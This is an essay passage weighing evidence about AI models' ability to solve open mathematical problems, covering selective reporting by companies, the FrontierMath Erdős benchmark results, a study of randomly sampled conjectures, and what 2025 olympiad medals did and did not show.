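Companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say less about the rest. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each but had not said how many other problems it had tried. If a model has a 2% chance of solving any given open problem, a company that tries it on 100 problems has an 87% chance of at least one success to announce, and readers who see only the success may greatly overestimate the model.

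The October release was more informative. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the 372. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that fixes the problems in advance. Bloom chose the 68 open Erdős problems he considered the most significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The table compares the results with the models' scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems all have known answers.

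| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. With larger budgets and more attempts, a pre-release version solved five. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Counting only the successful attempts can therefore greatly understate the cost of solving a problem.

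The Lean requirement makes the test harder than just finding a proof. The Lean translation of the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the deep theorem the disproof cites wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model with a $300 budget might find a proof like that but have no chance of formalising it.

Results on more ordinary conjectures look very different. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers in up to three rounds, using a stronger model for those still unsolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A second AI check accepted 84% of these, which would mean the models resolved just over half of the sample. No human experts verified the solutions, so the true figure may be lower.

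Many of the counterexamples were unremarkable. Of those from the first two rounds that passed the check, about 60% were objects a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard constructions. Some only exploited careless wording. For example, one model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element and was probably meant to be excluded. Third-round counterexamples typically needed less obvious changes or longer arguments. The models rarely introduced their own definitions, which is some evidence that they were not developing new concepts.

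The two tests suggest that AI can often settle a conjecture that few people have worked on, but only occasionally one that many people have worked on. Selective reporting hides this difference, but it doesn't diminish the successes. Claude Fable 5 solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, yet it found a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

### What this means for the 2025 medals

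AI can do more than recall contest methods. Those methods were not enough for the mathematicians who had worked on these problems, and no published answers existed for a model to remember. A weaker claim, that AI mainly combines techniques from the research literature, fits much of the evidence, but it also describes much human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart" used one of his own tricks, and he called the solutions deeply creative.

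Even so, the medals of 2025 were not sufficient evidence that AI could solve open research problems. Later models with more training solved those. Three months after the medals, OpenAI's celebrated Erdős solutions turned out to come from other people's papers, and in February 2026 the public models solved only two of the ten First Proof problems. A perfect olympiad score was not sufficient evidence either, since GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on the 2026 IMO problems but solved none of Bloom's problems.

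The mathematicians who urged caution were therefore right about what a gold medal showed, but those who expected research to remain out of reach for years underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI went from a gold medal to disproving Erdős's conjecture in ten months, while Buzzard had needed years of further study before he could help the researchers at Cambridge.

All of these successes are within mathematics, and people chose nearly all the questions. Research also involves proposing fruitful new concepts and conjectures that mathematicians find worth years of work, and neither the olympiad nor these solved problems have tested whether AI systems can do this.
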